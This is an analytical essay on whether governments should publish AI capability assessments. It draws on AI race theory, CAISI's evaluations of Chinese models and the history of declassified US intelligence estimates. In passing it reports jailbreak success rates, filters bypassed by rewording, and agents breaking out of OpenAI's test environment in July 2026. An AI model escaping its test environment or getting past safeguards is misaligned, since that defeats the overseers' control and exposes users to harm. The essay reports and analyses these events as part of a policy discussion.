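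*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments on how people respond to frightening claims about AI, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The researchers then asked them how worried they were about various risks.

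Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from nearer problems. The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. The result also suggests that people can take in an alarming claim without losing sight of other problems.

This still falls far short of testing panic. A headline in a survey comes from a researcher, and participants answer questions about it within minutes. If the director of the NSA announced that a named model could shut down the power grid, people would hear the warning from an authority, hear it repeated for days, and watch what their neighbours did. Runs depend on people seeing others react, for example by queuing, and participants answering a survey alone cannot see this.

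Many Americans are already worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll, one of five surveys compared by Our World in Data, found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An official who withholds an assessment to keep the public calm about AI is therefore too late. Most people have heard that AI may be dangerous, but they lack the detail they need to judge which dangers are serious and what to do about them.

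But polls cannot show what people would do after a warning. Someone who is "very concerned" about human survival may write to a senator, stop using a chatbot, or do nothing. The polls are also about AI in general, whereas an assessment might name a particular model and a particular bank. They also cannot show whether organizations would prepare, since a hospital's security depends more on its budget and staff than on how worried its patients are. Better evidence would come from watching what people do after a specific warning. If the Heron laboratory told hospitals about the flaw in the mail software one group at a time, it could count how many in each group installed the update and how many patients cancelled appointments.

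## What rival companies and states learn from a published assessment

Rival companies and foreign governments will read a published assessment closely, and it may change how fast they work and how careful they are. People who argue for withholding assessments expect a rival to speed up if it learns it is slightly behind. But a rival that knows little about its competitors may overestimate them, and learning their actual progress could lead it to slow down.

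### Capability, danger and the skill of the testers

Suppose a company called Osprey competes with Heron's developer, and Osprey's best model completes 44 of the 100 staged break-ins. When Osprey reads that Heron completes 46, it learns the race is close and may skip some safety tests to get ahead. If Osprey's model completed only 15, the company might decide it could not catch up soon and see less reason to rush.

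Osprey would react differently to the news that one rewording gets past Heron's filters in 3 tries out of 10. It could look for the same fault in its own filters, or advertise itself as the safer company. It could also notice that Heron's developer lost no customers over the fault, and spend less on its own filters. A foreign intelligence service that planned to steal Heron would remove the filters anyway, so it would care more about the 46.

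Osprey can also learn from the assessment how good the testers are. If they broke into a model 46 times when its developer had managed only 30, Osprey can copy their methods and learn more about its own model. Foreign governments will take warnings from skilled testers more seriously, and might accept their measurements as the basis for an agreement to slow down. If the testing is poor, a foreign developer may conclude that it could hide a dangerous ability from the testers.

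### *Racing to the Precipice*

Most of the theory concerns capability alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

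A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It has two options:

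- If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds safely times the value of a rival's success.
- If it cuts corners to win, it can expect almost *s* − Δ, its own chance of succeeding safely.

When the leader's safety level *s* is Δ/*e*, the follower gains nothing by cutting corners. If the leader is more careful than that, the follower gains by cutting corners, and the leader has to reduce its own precautions in response. The leader therefore settles on Δ/*e*, or on complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

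With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader tried 0.6 instead, the follower could expect a payoff of 0.3 from letting the leader win and almost 0.4 from cutting corners, so the follower would cut corners. A lead of 0.05 gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can take every precaution.

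An official who believed this might publish assessments that show a large lead and withhold those that show a narrow one. This would soon stop working, because rivals would learn that silence meant a close race.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even that. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A higher *µ* means that capability matters more relative to corner-cutting. With two teams, a team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), so weak teams take the biggest risks. If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose *µ*/(2*e*). In both cases, the safety level is capped at 1.

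Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The table doesn't support the general claim in the paper's abstract, which people often cite, that danger increases the more teams know about one another. In the first row, public knowledge lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the text that this can happen when *µ* and *e* are both low.

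Complete ignorance is safest in every row, and in 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were in that position, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. But no publication policy can produce complete ignorance, because companies test their own models. A company or government deciding whether to publish is therefore choosing between the last two columns, and which of those is safer depends on the numbers.

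### A race that luck can decide

The better team does not always win a real race. Soviet physicists, for example, discovered that graphite could be used to control a nuclear reaction before Enrico Fermi used it, but they failed to apply the discovery to their own programme. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore added luck to the theory. If the two sides' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

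exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The parameter *m* measures the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each side has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As *m* grows, the chance that the side with the higher score wins approaches certainty, which is what Armstrong and colleagues had assumed.

Suppose two equally capable states with an enmity of 0.9 both start at complete safety. Each has an expected value of 0.55, because it is equally likely to win, which is worth 1, or lose, which is worth 0.1. If one state cuts its safety level to 0.9 when *m* = 1, its chance of winning rises only from 50% to 52.5%, and its expected value falls to 0.52 because it now risks a disaster. When *m* = 6, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 65% and its expected value to 0.62, so the state has an incentive to reduce safety.

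The equations imply that two such states that know they are equal will stay at complete safety as long as *m* is below about 2.2. Their safety level falls to 0.44 at *m* = 5 and 0.22 at *m* = 10.

Luck makes public knowledge safer because it removes most of the reward for a small cut in safety, and such cuts make a close race dangerous when capabilities are public. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that cannot tell how far behind they are, and luck does less to reduce the risks they take. With the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues used in their main simulation, private knowledge was more dangerous when *m* was below 6, and public knowledge was more dangerous above 6, where luck matters less. Secrecy still gains little when luck plays no part. If the better performer always wins, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a 49% chance of disaster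 with those values, whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since a loser can cause an accident while testing its technology. But this change raises the risk whether or not capabilities are public, so the disagreement about publication comes from how the models treat luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager ask readers of their plain-language summary not to rely too heavily on any one such theory, including theirs.

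Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology builds on an existing one and researchers can predict their progress. That description fits frontier AI better in 2026 than it did in 2013, which is an argument for secrecy. But their theory assumes one race with one winner, whereas AI companies have so far overtaken one another repeatedly without any of them winning permanently.

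The best historical example that Emery-Xu and colleagues give is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly revealed its real strength. They may be right, but their theory also predicts that a state with a large, known lead will relax, and the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew that it was ahead.

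A state that knows it is far behind may not become more cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a wide gap between competitors creates more risk when they are very hostile and less when they are not. In that model, presented in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

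### When states reveal what they know

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2020) studied how states decide whether to reveal military capabilities that lose their value once an enemy knows about them. Revealing one may deter the enemy, but it also gives the enemy a chance to respond. They argue that a state is more willing to reveal a capability if it has other ways to do the same job and if the enemy would struggle to counter it. Late in the Cold War, the United States let the Soviet Union see how well it could track Soviet missile submarines, but hid Canopy Wing, a programme to disrupt Soviet military communications.

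This reasoning fits American secrecy about AI quite well. If the NSA has a model that finds flaws in foreign networks, announcing it would prompt the networks' owners to fix those flaws. But publishing a test score for a Chinese model that anyone can download reveals almost nothing.

States also hold back what they know about others. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson's *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) studies governments that had intelligence about secret nuclear programmes and wanted to use it, but could not publish it without exposing their sources. Sharing is easier when an international body can receive such intelligence and keep it confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency became better at this in the 1990s, and the United States then shared more intelligence with it. This kind of graded disclosure between states could work for AI if rival governments trusted the same testers,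 but no body has that trust yet.

An earlier article by Carnegie and Carson, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), describes a less obvious reason for silence, which is that when a government exposes a country for breaking the rules, other countries may conclude that cheating is common and that they should cheat too. A published finding that one AI company had ignored its safety rules might affect its competitors in the same way. But a company that expects nobody to expose it has less reason to follow the rules.

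The most ambitious recent disclosures came before Russia invaded Ukraine. From late 2021, American officials publicly described Russia's troop movements and plans. In January 2022 they said Russia had sent operatives to stage an incident as a pretext for war, and on February 3 they said it planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack. When a reporter asked for evidence of the film, the State Department's spokesman gave none beyond the announcement itself.

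Huw Dylan and Thomas Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, judged that the disclosures had failed to deter Russia's invasion on February 24 but had helped to unite Ukraine's allies and spoil Russia's pretexts. Several European governments had doubted the warnings, partly because they remembered the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. David Gioe and Michael Morell (2024), in *Spy and Tell*, see promise in such disclosures but warn that governments may lose sources or release intelligence selectively. Disclosure can also relieve pressure on a rival, as critics said the 2007 American intelligence estimate on Iran did.

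If warnings about AI work like the American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a warning about a rival's model will do more to prepare allies than to change the rival's plans. Allies had to wait for the invasion to find out whether the Americans were right, but they can download an open-weight model and test it themselves.

### What CAISI reported about the gap with China

CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, described a wide gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones. According to NIST's summary, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. One American model cost 35% less to run at a similar level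 of performance.

CAISI has since described the gap mostly in months. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. These comparisons are with publicly available models, so they leave out any that American companies had not released.

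A lead measured in months can be converted to the units used in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that model, complete safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so the lead, Δ, is the number of months ahead divided by the number of months that complete precautions would take. If those precautions would take a year and enmity is 0.5, a leader who is eight months ahead can take all of them. A leader who is only two months ahead would choose a safety level of 0.33, with a 67% chance of disaster.

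CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek put the gap at two months. An American company that believed DeepSeek would have had more reason to rush than one that believed CAISI. Developers usually advertise their capabilities whether or not governments publish assessments, so an accurate official assessment may mainly correct exaggerated claims and reduce the pressure to race.

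An American company's closest competitors are other American companies, and CAISI does not publish how far apart they are. The size of any measured gap also depends on the tests. In CAISI's results, V4 was on average only three percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 across three mathematics contests and a set of graduate-level science questions, but it was 34 points behind on CAISI's private software engineering test and 39 behind on a hacking test.

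News outlets can therefore honestly report very different gaps. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covered the V4 evaluation. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in its headline that China was closing the gap, and in October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record.

### How Chinese officials and developers have answered

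Chinese officials have objected more directly to accusations of copying than to test scores. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American officials accused the company of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and argued that distillation was common in both countries. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale" in a published advisory. The foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded smears and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

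The difference makes sense because a company can fix an embarrassingly low score with its next model, while an accusation of theft can lead to sanctions.

Some Chinese readers take American warnings about Chinese AI as compliments. Huxiu's *American hawks' report makes a rare admission of “losing on two fronts”* (2026, title translated from Chinese) is a reprint of a Washington think tank's report on the dangers of Chinese AI, with an introduction that describes such reports as lobbying for the suppression of China. The think tank wanted the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. That would warn American users sooner, but this example suggests it might also give Chinese companies regular publicity.

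The developers' behaviour is more encouraging. On August 14, four weeks after CAISI published its finding that GLM-5.2 would help with hacking, Z.ai warned that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* considered Z.ai the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds. Whether CAISI's finding influenced Z.ai is unknown, and the warning also advertised the model's abilities.

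Z.ai also published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within days with a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best. So the scores reached a rival, and its first public response was a safety argument, though OpenAI also has a commercial reason to warn people about open models because it sells closed ones.

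### Publishing only on rivals

Readers have reason to distrust a government that tests everyone's models but publishes only its rivals' faults. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave them more reason in September 2025 when he presented the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a statement describing the report as confirmation of long-standing warnings about Chinese models.

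In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the AI developer Hartford complained that the report had led people online to claim that DeepSeek's models contained spyware. He is right that CAISI showed no evidence of any. But CAISI's listed findings are about how easily outsiders can trick the models, which is a different problem from the maker rigging them, so his complaint applies better to Lutnick and the people online than to the testers.

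The president's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so CAISI did not choose its subjects freely. Its later reports also include results that a propagandist would have left out. Seven months after Lutnick's department called DeepSeek more expensive, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. It found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open models. Before publishing its criticisms of V4, CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

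Outsiders can check much of the rest. Anyone with enough computing power can run the public tests on the Chinese models, and Britain's institute put its name to the Kimi K3 results. The American results in each comparison are harder to check. For Kimi K3, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which outsiders cannot do, and NIST's text does not name those models.

The selection therefore does little harm to CAISI's credibility about Chinese models, but readers can learn nothing about American models from its silence, because CAISI apparently would not publish a finding that an American model was as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek's. A business that reads only CAISI's reports would see many faults in Chinese models and might wrongly assume that American models had none. Even one critical report on an American model would make the reports on Chinese models more persuasive.

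### Christiano's case for sharing, and the reply

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for publishing what AI models can do even if it helps competitors. He wrote the piece at the request of ARC Evals, the group that became METR. He argued that developers take too few precautions when they underestimate their own models, and that governments tend to act only once they have seen what the models can do. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

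One objection to publication is that it speeds up the race. Investors who learn that models are better than they thought will put in more money, and competitors can use a good description of a model's limitations to decide what to work on. Christiano accepts that both effects are real but thinks the benefits are larger, by a factor of five to ten at a "wild guess". He reasons that the people who build these models already know roughly what they can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else.

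He also thinks that speeding up AI progress now slows it later, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner. He guesses that each day gained now by improving AI agents slows later progress by about half a day, though he finds anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. At half a day, the gain and loss balance if a day of preparation later is worth two today. He thinks it is worth at least that, since people will work harder on safety once the danger is obvious. If the later slowdown is only a tenth of a day, a later day would have to be worth ten today.

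These are one person's guesses, and part of the argument now looks weak. Christiano was relaxed about speeding up AI agents because he expected them to work in steps that people could follow, and he thought they might reach human-level usefulness before they started cheating seriously. That is hard to believe after agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. His point about who learns from publication doesn't depend on his view of agents and still seems right.

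Some parts of an assessment are more useful to rivals than others. An overall conclusion mostly informs outsiders, who know least. Christiano wanted ARC Evals eventually to share transcripts and the designs of the agents it tested, as well as results, and those designs would be most useful to competing engineers. Osprey's engineers, for example, would learn little they could use from Heron's score of 46, but a lot from the tools the testers built to get it. Anthropic gave this sort of reason in October 2026 when it removed evidence from METR's assessment of its research.

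Christiano's argument also includes a reader that both race theories leave out, a government that can set rules for the racers. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.05, the leader's safety level was 0.1. If a regulator read the assessment and required both teams to keep a safety level of at least 0.8, the leader could go up to about 0.85 without letting the follower win by cutting corners, and the chance of disaster would fall from 90% to about 15%. The regulator could learn of the danger from a confidential report, but legislators would probably need to see public evidence before giving it the power to act. No regulator has authority over both American and Chinese companies, so a minimum that covered both would need an agreement, and each government would have to believe the other's tests.

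## What publication did to National Intelligence Estimates

The United States has several times published part of a secret assessment of a foreign danger, and in some cases anyone can now compare the published text with what officials read. National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) are the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgments. The agencies write them for the president, senior officials and Congress, and normally keep them classified.

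### How the agencies write an estimate

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, manages the writing of National Intelligence Estimates. An official or a congressional committee usually requests an estimate. The Council's national intelligence officers each cover a region or a subject, and one of them sets out the questions and sends them to the intelligence agencies for comment. An analyst, often on loan from the CIA, writes a draft. Each agency reviews it separately, and then the agencies' representatives meet to go through it line by line, sometimes for several days at a time. The heads of the agencies approve the final text.

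The agencies state how likely they think something is and, separately, how good their evidence is. "Probably" means better than even odds. High confidence generally means that the information is good, moderate confidence that it is plausible but needs more corroboration, and low confidence that it is fragmentary or questionable. So the agencies can have low confidence that something is probable, as they did in 2007 when they judged that Iran had probably imported some material it could use in a nuclear weapon.

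An agency that disagrees can record its dissent in a footnote or a separate passage. The part presidents have released most often is the key judgments, the summary conclusions at the start of the estimate.

| Estimate | What the public got | Who chose it | What was lost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2002 | A white paper, three days after the classified estimate | Intelligence officials, after a White House request | Confidence levels, many caveats, the names of dissenting agencies | Congress voted to authorize war a week later. |
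| Terrorism, 2006 | Leaked findings, then about four of 30 pages | Unnamed officials, then President Bush | Detail and evidence | Both parties quoted it in an election campaign. |
| Iran, 2007 | About three of 140 pages | President Bush, against the intelligence director's policy | Context about uranium enrichment | Support for new sanctions weakened for a time. |
| Climate, 2021 | The estimate itself | The intelligence director's office | Nothing that outsiders have identified | Experts criticized the content. |

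### Iraq, October 2002

In September 2002, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an NIE on Iraq's weapons programmes before Congress voted on going to war. Intelligence agencies often take months to write an NIE, but they finished this one within weeks, on October 1. On October 4, the director of central intelligence published a white paper with nearly the same key judgments in the same order.

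The white paper began separately from the estimate. A CIA analyst started drafting it in May, after a committee of the White House's National Security Council asked for a public paper. The National Intelligence Council's staff later decided that the draft needed a stronger summary, so they took the estimate's key judgments and declassified what they thought they could use. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two texts in its 2004 report on the intelligence failures before the war.

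| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably has 100 to 500 metric tons | Iraq probably has "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thinks they "probably are not part of the program" to make nuclear weapons | "Some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
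| Drones | Air Force intelligence "does not agree" that their main purpose is to deliver chemical or biological weapons | "Most analysts" think one is probably for biological weapons |
| Biological attack | Lists ways Iraq could deliver an agent | Adds "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Use of the weapons | "Low confidence" about when Saddam Hussein would use them | Nothing |

Officials gave the committee innocent reasons for most of the cuts. The intelligence officer in charge had told the drafter in May to avoid "we", because nobody yet knew whether the paper would name an author. The officer called this a matter of style, and thought the heading "key judgments" showed that everything below it was a judgment. But the committee found that a 1998 white paper on the same subject had used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt, with phrases such as "Iraq probably".

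Officials said they left out the names of dissenting agencies so that Iraq would not learn which cover story Americans might believe. If an American agency thought the aluminium tubes were for rockets, Iraq could say so too. The argument is reasonable, but the white paper mentioned the theory that the tubes were for conventional weapons anyway. It mainly omitted the name of the agency that held this theory. The name mattered because the agency was the Energy Department, which employed the government's nuclear experts.

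Even the classified estimate gave a misleading count of the agencies' views. It stated that "most agencies" linked the tubes to a nuclear programme, but two of those mainly collect intelligence, by intercepting communications and taking satellite pictures. The four agencies that weighed all the evidence split two to two.

The most damaging cut may have been the section on whether Iraq would use its weapons. The agencies had low confidence in their ability to judge whether Saddam Hussein would attack the United States secretly or share weapons with al-Qaeda. One official told the committee that they left this section out partly because of the low confidence, and partly because publishing it would mean "basically telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". The worry about tipping off Saddam was reasonable, but low confidence was a poor reason to leave the section out. Members of Congress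 were about to vote on a war meant to prevent those attacks and needed to know how little the agencies knew about them.

The committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public, and that the white paper overstated the threat to the American homeland. In the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said that neither the director of central intelligence nor the head of the Council could explain who had added the words about the homeland. The committee found no evidence that administration officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments.

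Its senior Democrat, Jay Rockefeller, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards greater danger. That was mostly true, but the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) lists some exceptions. For example, the public paper omitted a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. The exceptions suggest that haste and a muddled purpose explain at least some of the changes.

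Even a faithful summary would have misinformed the public, because Iraq had no such stockpiles. A presidential commission later found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. But readers of a faithful summary would have known that the government's nuclear experts doubted the main evidence for a nuclear programme. Senators on the intelligence committee could read both versions before the vote but could not publish the classified one.

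In July 2003, four months after the invasion, the White House released excerpts of the classified estimate. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces them, with a dissent in which the State Department's intelligence bureau called claims that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". President Bush had allegedly let an aide give a reporter similar information from the estimate ten days before the release, according to the National Security Archive's *What the President Leaked* (2006).

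### Britain's dossier

On September 24, 2002, Prime Minister Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The dossier named the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior officials who assess intelligence for British ministers, as its author. Lord Butler, who led the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), wrote that the JIC's name gave the document a "badge of objectivity". According to Salon (2004), the dossier left out the many caveats about reliability and missing information that JIC assessments usually contain.

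One of its claims was that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Butler's committee found the claim unclear and thought it should not have appeared in that form. It also found that the government had put more weight on the intelligence than it justified, but saw "no evidence of deliberate distortion", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). Blair had made matters worse by telling Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative" (PBS (2004), quoting the review).

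The Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, also found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the text. The JIC had accepted ownership of a document designed to "make the case" for action, and failed to tell Blair that the intelligence did not establish beyond doubt that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons. A committee that has put its name to a government's case will find it awkward to correct that case later. The government went on to judge Iraq's denials and the work of weapons inspectors partly against the dossier, and the inquiry found that the dossier's judgments went unchallenged until the invasion.

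Butler's committee recommended clearly separating the government's case from the JIC's assessment, perhaps in two documents. Blair accepted this but doubted that it would have changed how people received the intelligence in 2002. He had an obvious interest in thinking so, though he may have been right about most readers. Still, a separate assessment would have given members of Parliament a second text to compare with his speech.

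Both governments overstated what their intelligence showed, and investigators in both countries found no improper pressure on the people who assessed it. If an investigation of CAISI found that the White House had never pressured its staff, that would not show that the centre's public summaries matched its findings. Somebody would have to compare the summaries with the findings to establish that.

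### Terrorism, 2006

Six weeks before the 2006 congressional elections, the New York Times revealed a classified estimate on terrorism that the intelligence agencies had finished in April. The article, *Spy Agencies Say Iraq War Worsens Terrorism Threat* (Mazzetti, 2006), cited officials who said the agencies had found that the Iraq war was helping to produce a new generation of Islamic radicals.

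Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, complained that reporting only a few of the judgments distorted the estimate as a whole (*Statement by the Director of National Intelligence*, 2006). Two days later Bush declassified the key judgments, saying "You can read it for yourself" (remarks collected by the Federation of American Scientists, 2006).

People who read the published text found that the leak had been roughly right. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Goes Public With Terror Study*, the agencies did not explicitly conclude that the war had increased the danger to Americans, but they mentioned Iraq six times and called the conflict a "cause celebre" for jihadists. The text also included some better news, such as serious damage to al-Qaeda's leadership. Republicans and Democrats each quoted the parts that suited them.

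The White House refused to release the other 26 or so pages, saying they could endanger American operatives. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had read the whole estimate and said she was not calling the key judgments "an unfair representation of the report" (Los Angeles Times' *White House Holds Ground on Terror Study*). Democrats might reasonably have suspected that the withheld pages were worse. Because Harman opposed the president, her statement did more to answer that suspicion than any official's could, and it revealed nothing secret.

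### Iran, December 2007

On October 24, 2007, the new director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, told his workforce that his policy was not to declassify key judgments. On November 27 the agency heads approved an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme and decided to keep it secret, but Bush released its key judgments on December 3.

In the opening sentence, the agencies judged with high confidence that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". In a footnote, they defined the program as designing a weapon and enriching uranium in secret. This excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian, which was continuing and was the main target of American diplomacy. A country needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, and Treverton writes that obtaining this material, rather than designing the weapon, would determine how soon Iran could have one.

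The agencies led with the halt because, after the Iraq failure, they had adopted a standard of drawing attention to any judgment that had changed. In 2005 they had said that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. An official who followed Iran would want to know first what was new, but many other readers took the opening to mean that the danger had passed.

The published text had nearly everything the Iraq white paper lacked. It gave a confidence level for most judgments, explained the terms, named the agencies that disagreed and compared the new judgments with those of 2005. People still misread it because only a footnote explained which question the first sentence answered.

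Bruno (2007) reports in *A December Surprise on Iran Intelligence* that American diplomats had spent that week seeking Chinese and European support for a third round of United Nations sanctions. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory", and Bush later wrote that momentum for sanctions had faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. The release may have delayed or weakened the sanctions campaign, but the Security Council still adopted a third round three months later.

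How much of this counts as harm from publication is debatable. Governments that became less worried because Iran had stopped designing a bomb were responding to accurate information, but those that thought enrichment had stopped too had misunderstood, which better writing could have prevented.

Keeping the estimate secret might not have worked either. Vice President Dick Cheney said that "everything leaks". Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, thought there was also a principled reason to release it. The United States had used its agencies' judgments to persuade other countries to act against Iran, so it had a duty to tell them that one judgment had changed. But in a speech quoted by Emptywheel (2009), he complained that the White House had ordered the release and then "declined to take responsibility" for it. Some critics therefore assumed that analysts had published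 the findings to constrain the president (Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009)). The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2008) described a "relentless guerrilla campaign" by analysts against Bush's policies. The press release could easily have said who ordered publication and why.

Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, told Treverton that he had felt trapped. The key judgments needed rewriting for the public, but Congress would compare the public text with the classified version, and any difference would look like manipulation. The fear of comparison kept the public text faithful to the classified one, as it had not in 2002, but it also left the public with a text written for experts.

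McConnell decided afterwards that key judgments should stay classified if possible, but that analysts should write them with full context in case they were released. Treverton goes further and advises analysts to assume that key judgments will become public. Twelve years later, in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, Fingar wrote that new reviews had confirmed the findings several times. He found it hard to disagree with Bush's reasons for making the findings public, but he still wanted governments to delay releasing most assessments. He also wanted them to protect authors' names, because critics had attacked individual analysts.

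Congress began to look for alternatives. Instead of an NIE, its defence bill for 2010 asked for regular reports on the nuclear ambitions of certain states and groups, with unclassified summaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. Authors who know from the start that they need a public summary have time to write one properly.

### Climate, 2021

In 2008 the Council finished an assessment of what climate change would mean for national security. Fingar gave Congress an unclassified statement about it, but the assessment itself was classified. In October 2021 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the first full NIE on the subject, which President Biden had requested (ODNI 2021).

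The agencies were pessimistic about international cooperation on climate and published their estimate ten days before a major climate summit in Glasgow, but it caused nothing like the uproar over the Iran estimate. Outside experts argued about its substance. CSIS's *New National Intelligence Estimate on Climate Change* criticizes the estimate for underplaying food security. Rod Schoonover, a former environment director at the Council, praised it but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that it lacked a single opening statement conveying how serious and immediate the risks were.

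The climate change estimate shows that the agencies can publish an NIE without obvious damage, but it was an easy case because much of the evidence comes from published science and no foreign government can conceal changes in the climate. An estimate that depended on a secret source in Iran would have to omit much more.

### Whether analysts write differently when they expect publication

McConnell set out the official version of the candour argument in a memo of October 2007. He saw "both a real and a perceived danger" that analysts would take "less bold approaches" if they expected their estimates to be released, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates* (2007). The quoted passages contain no example of this.

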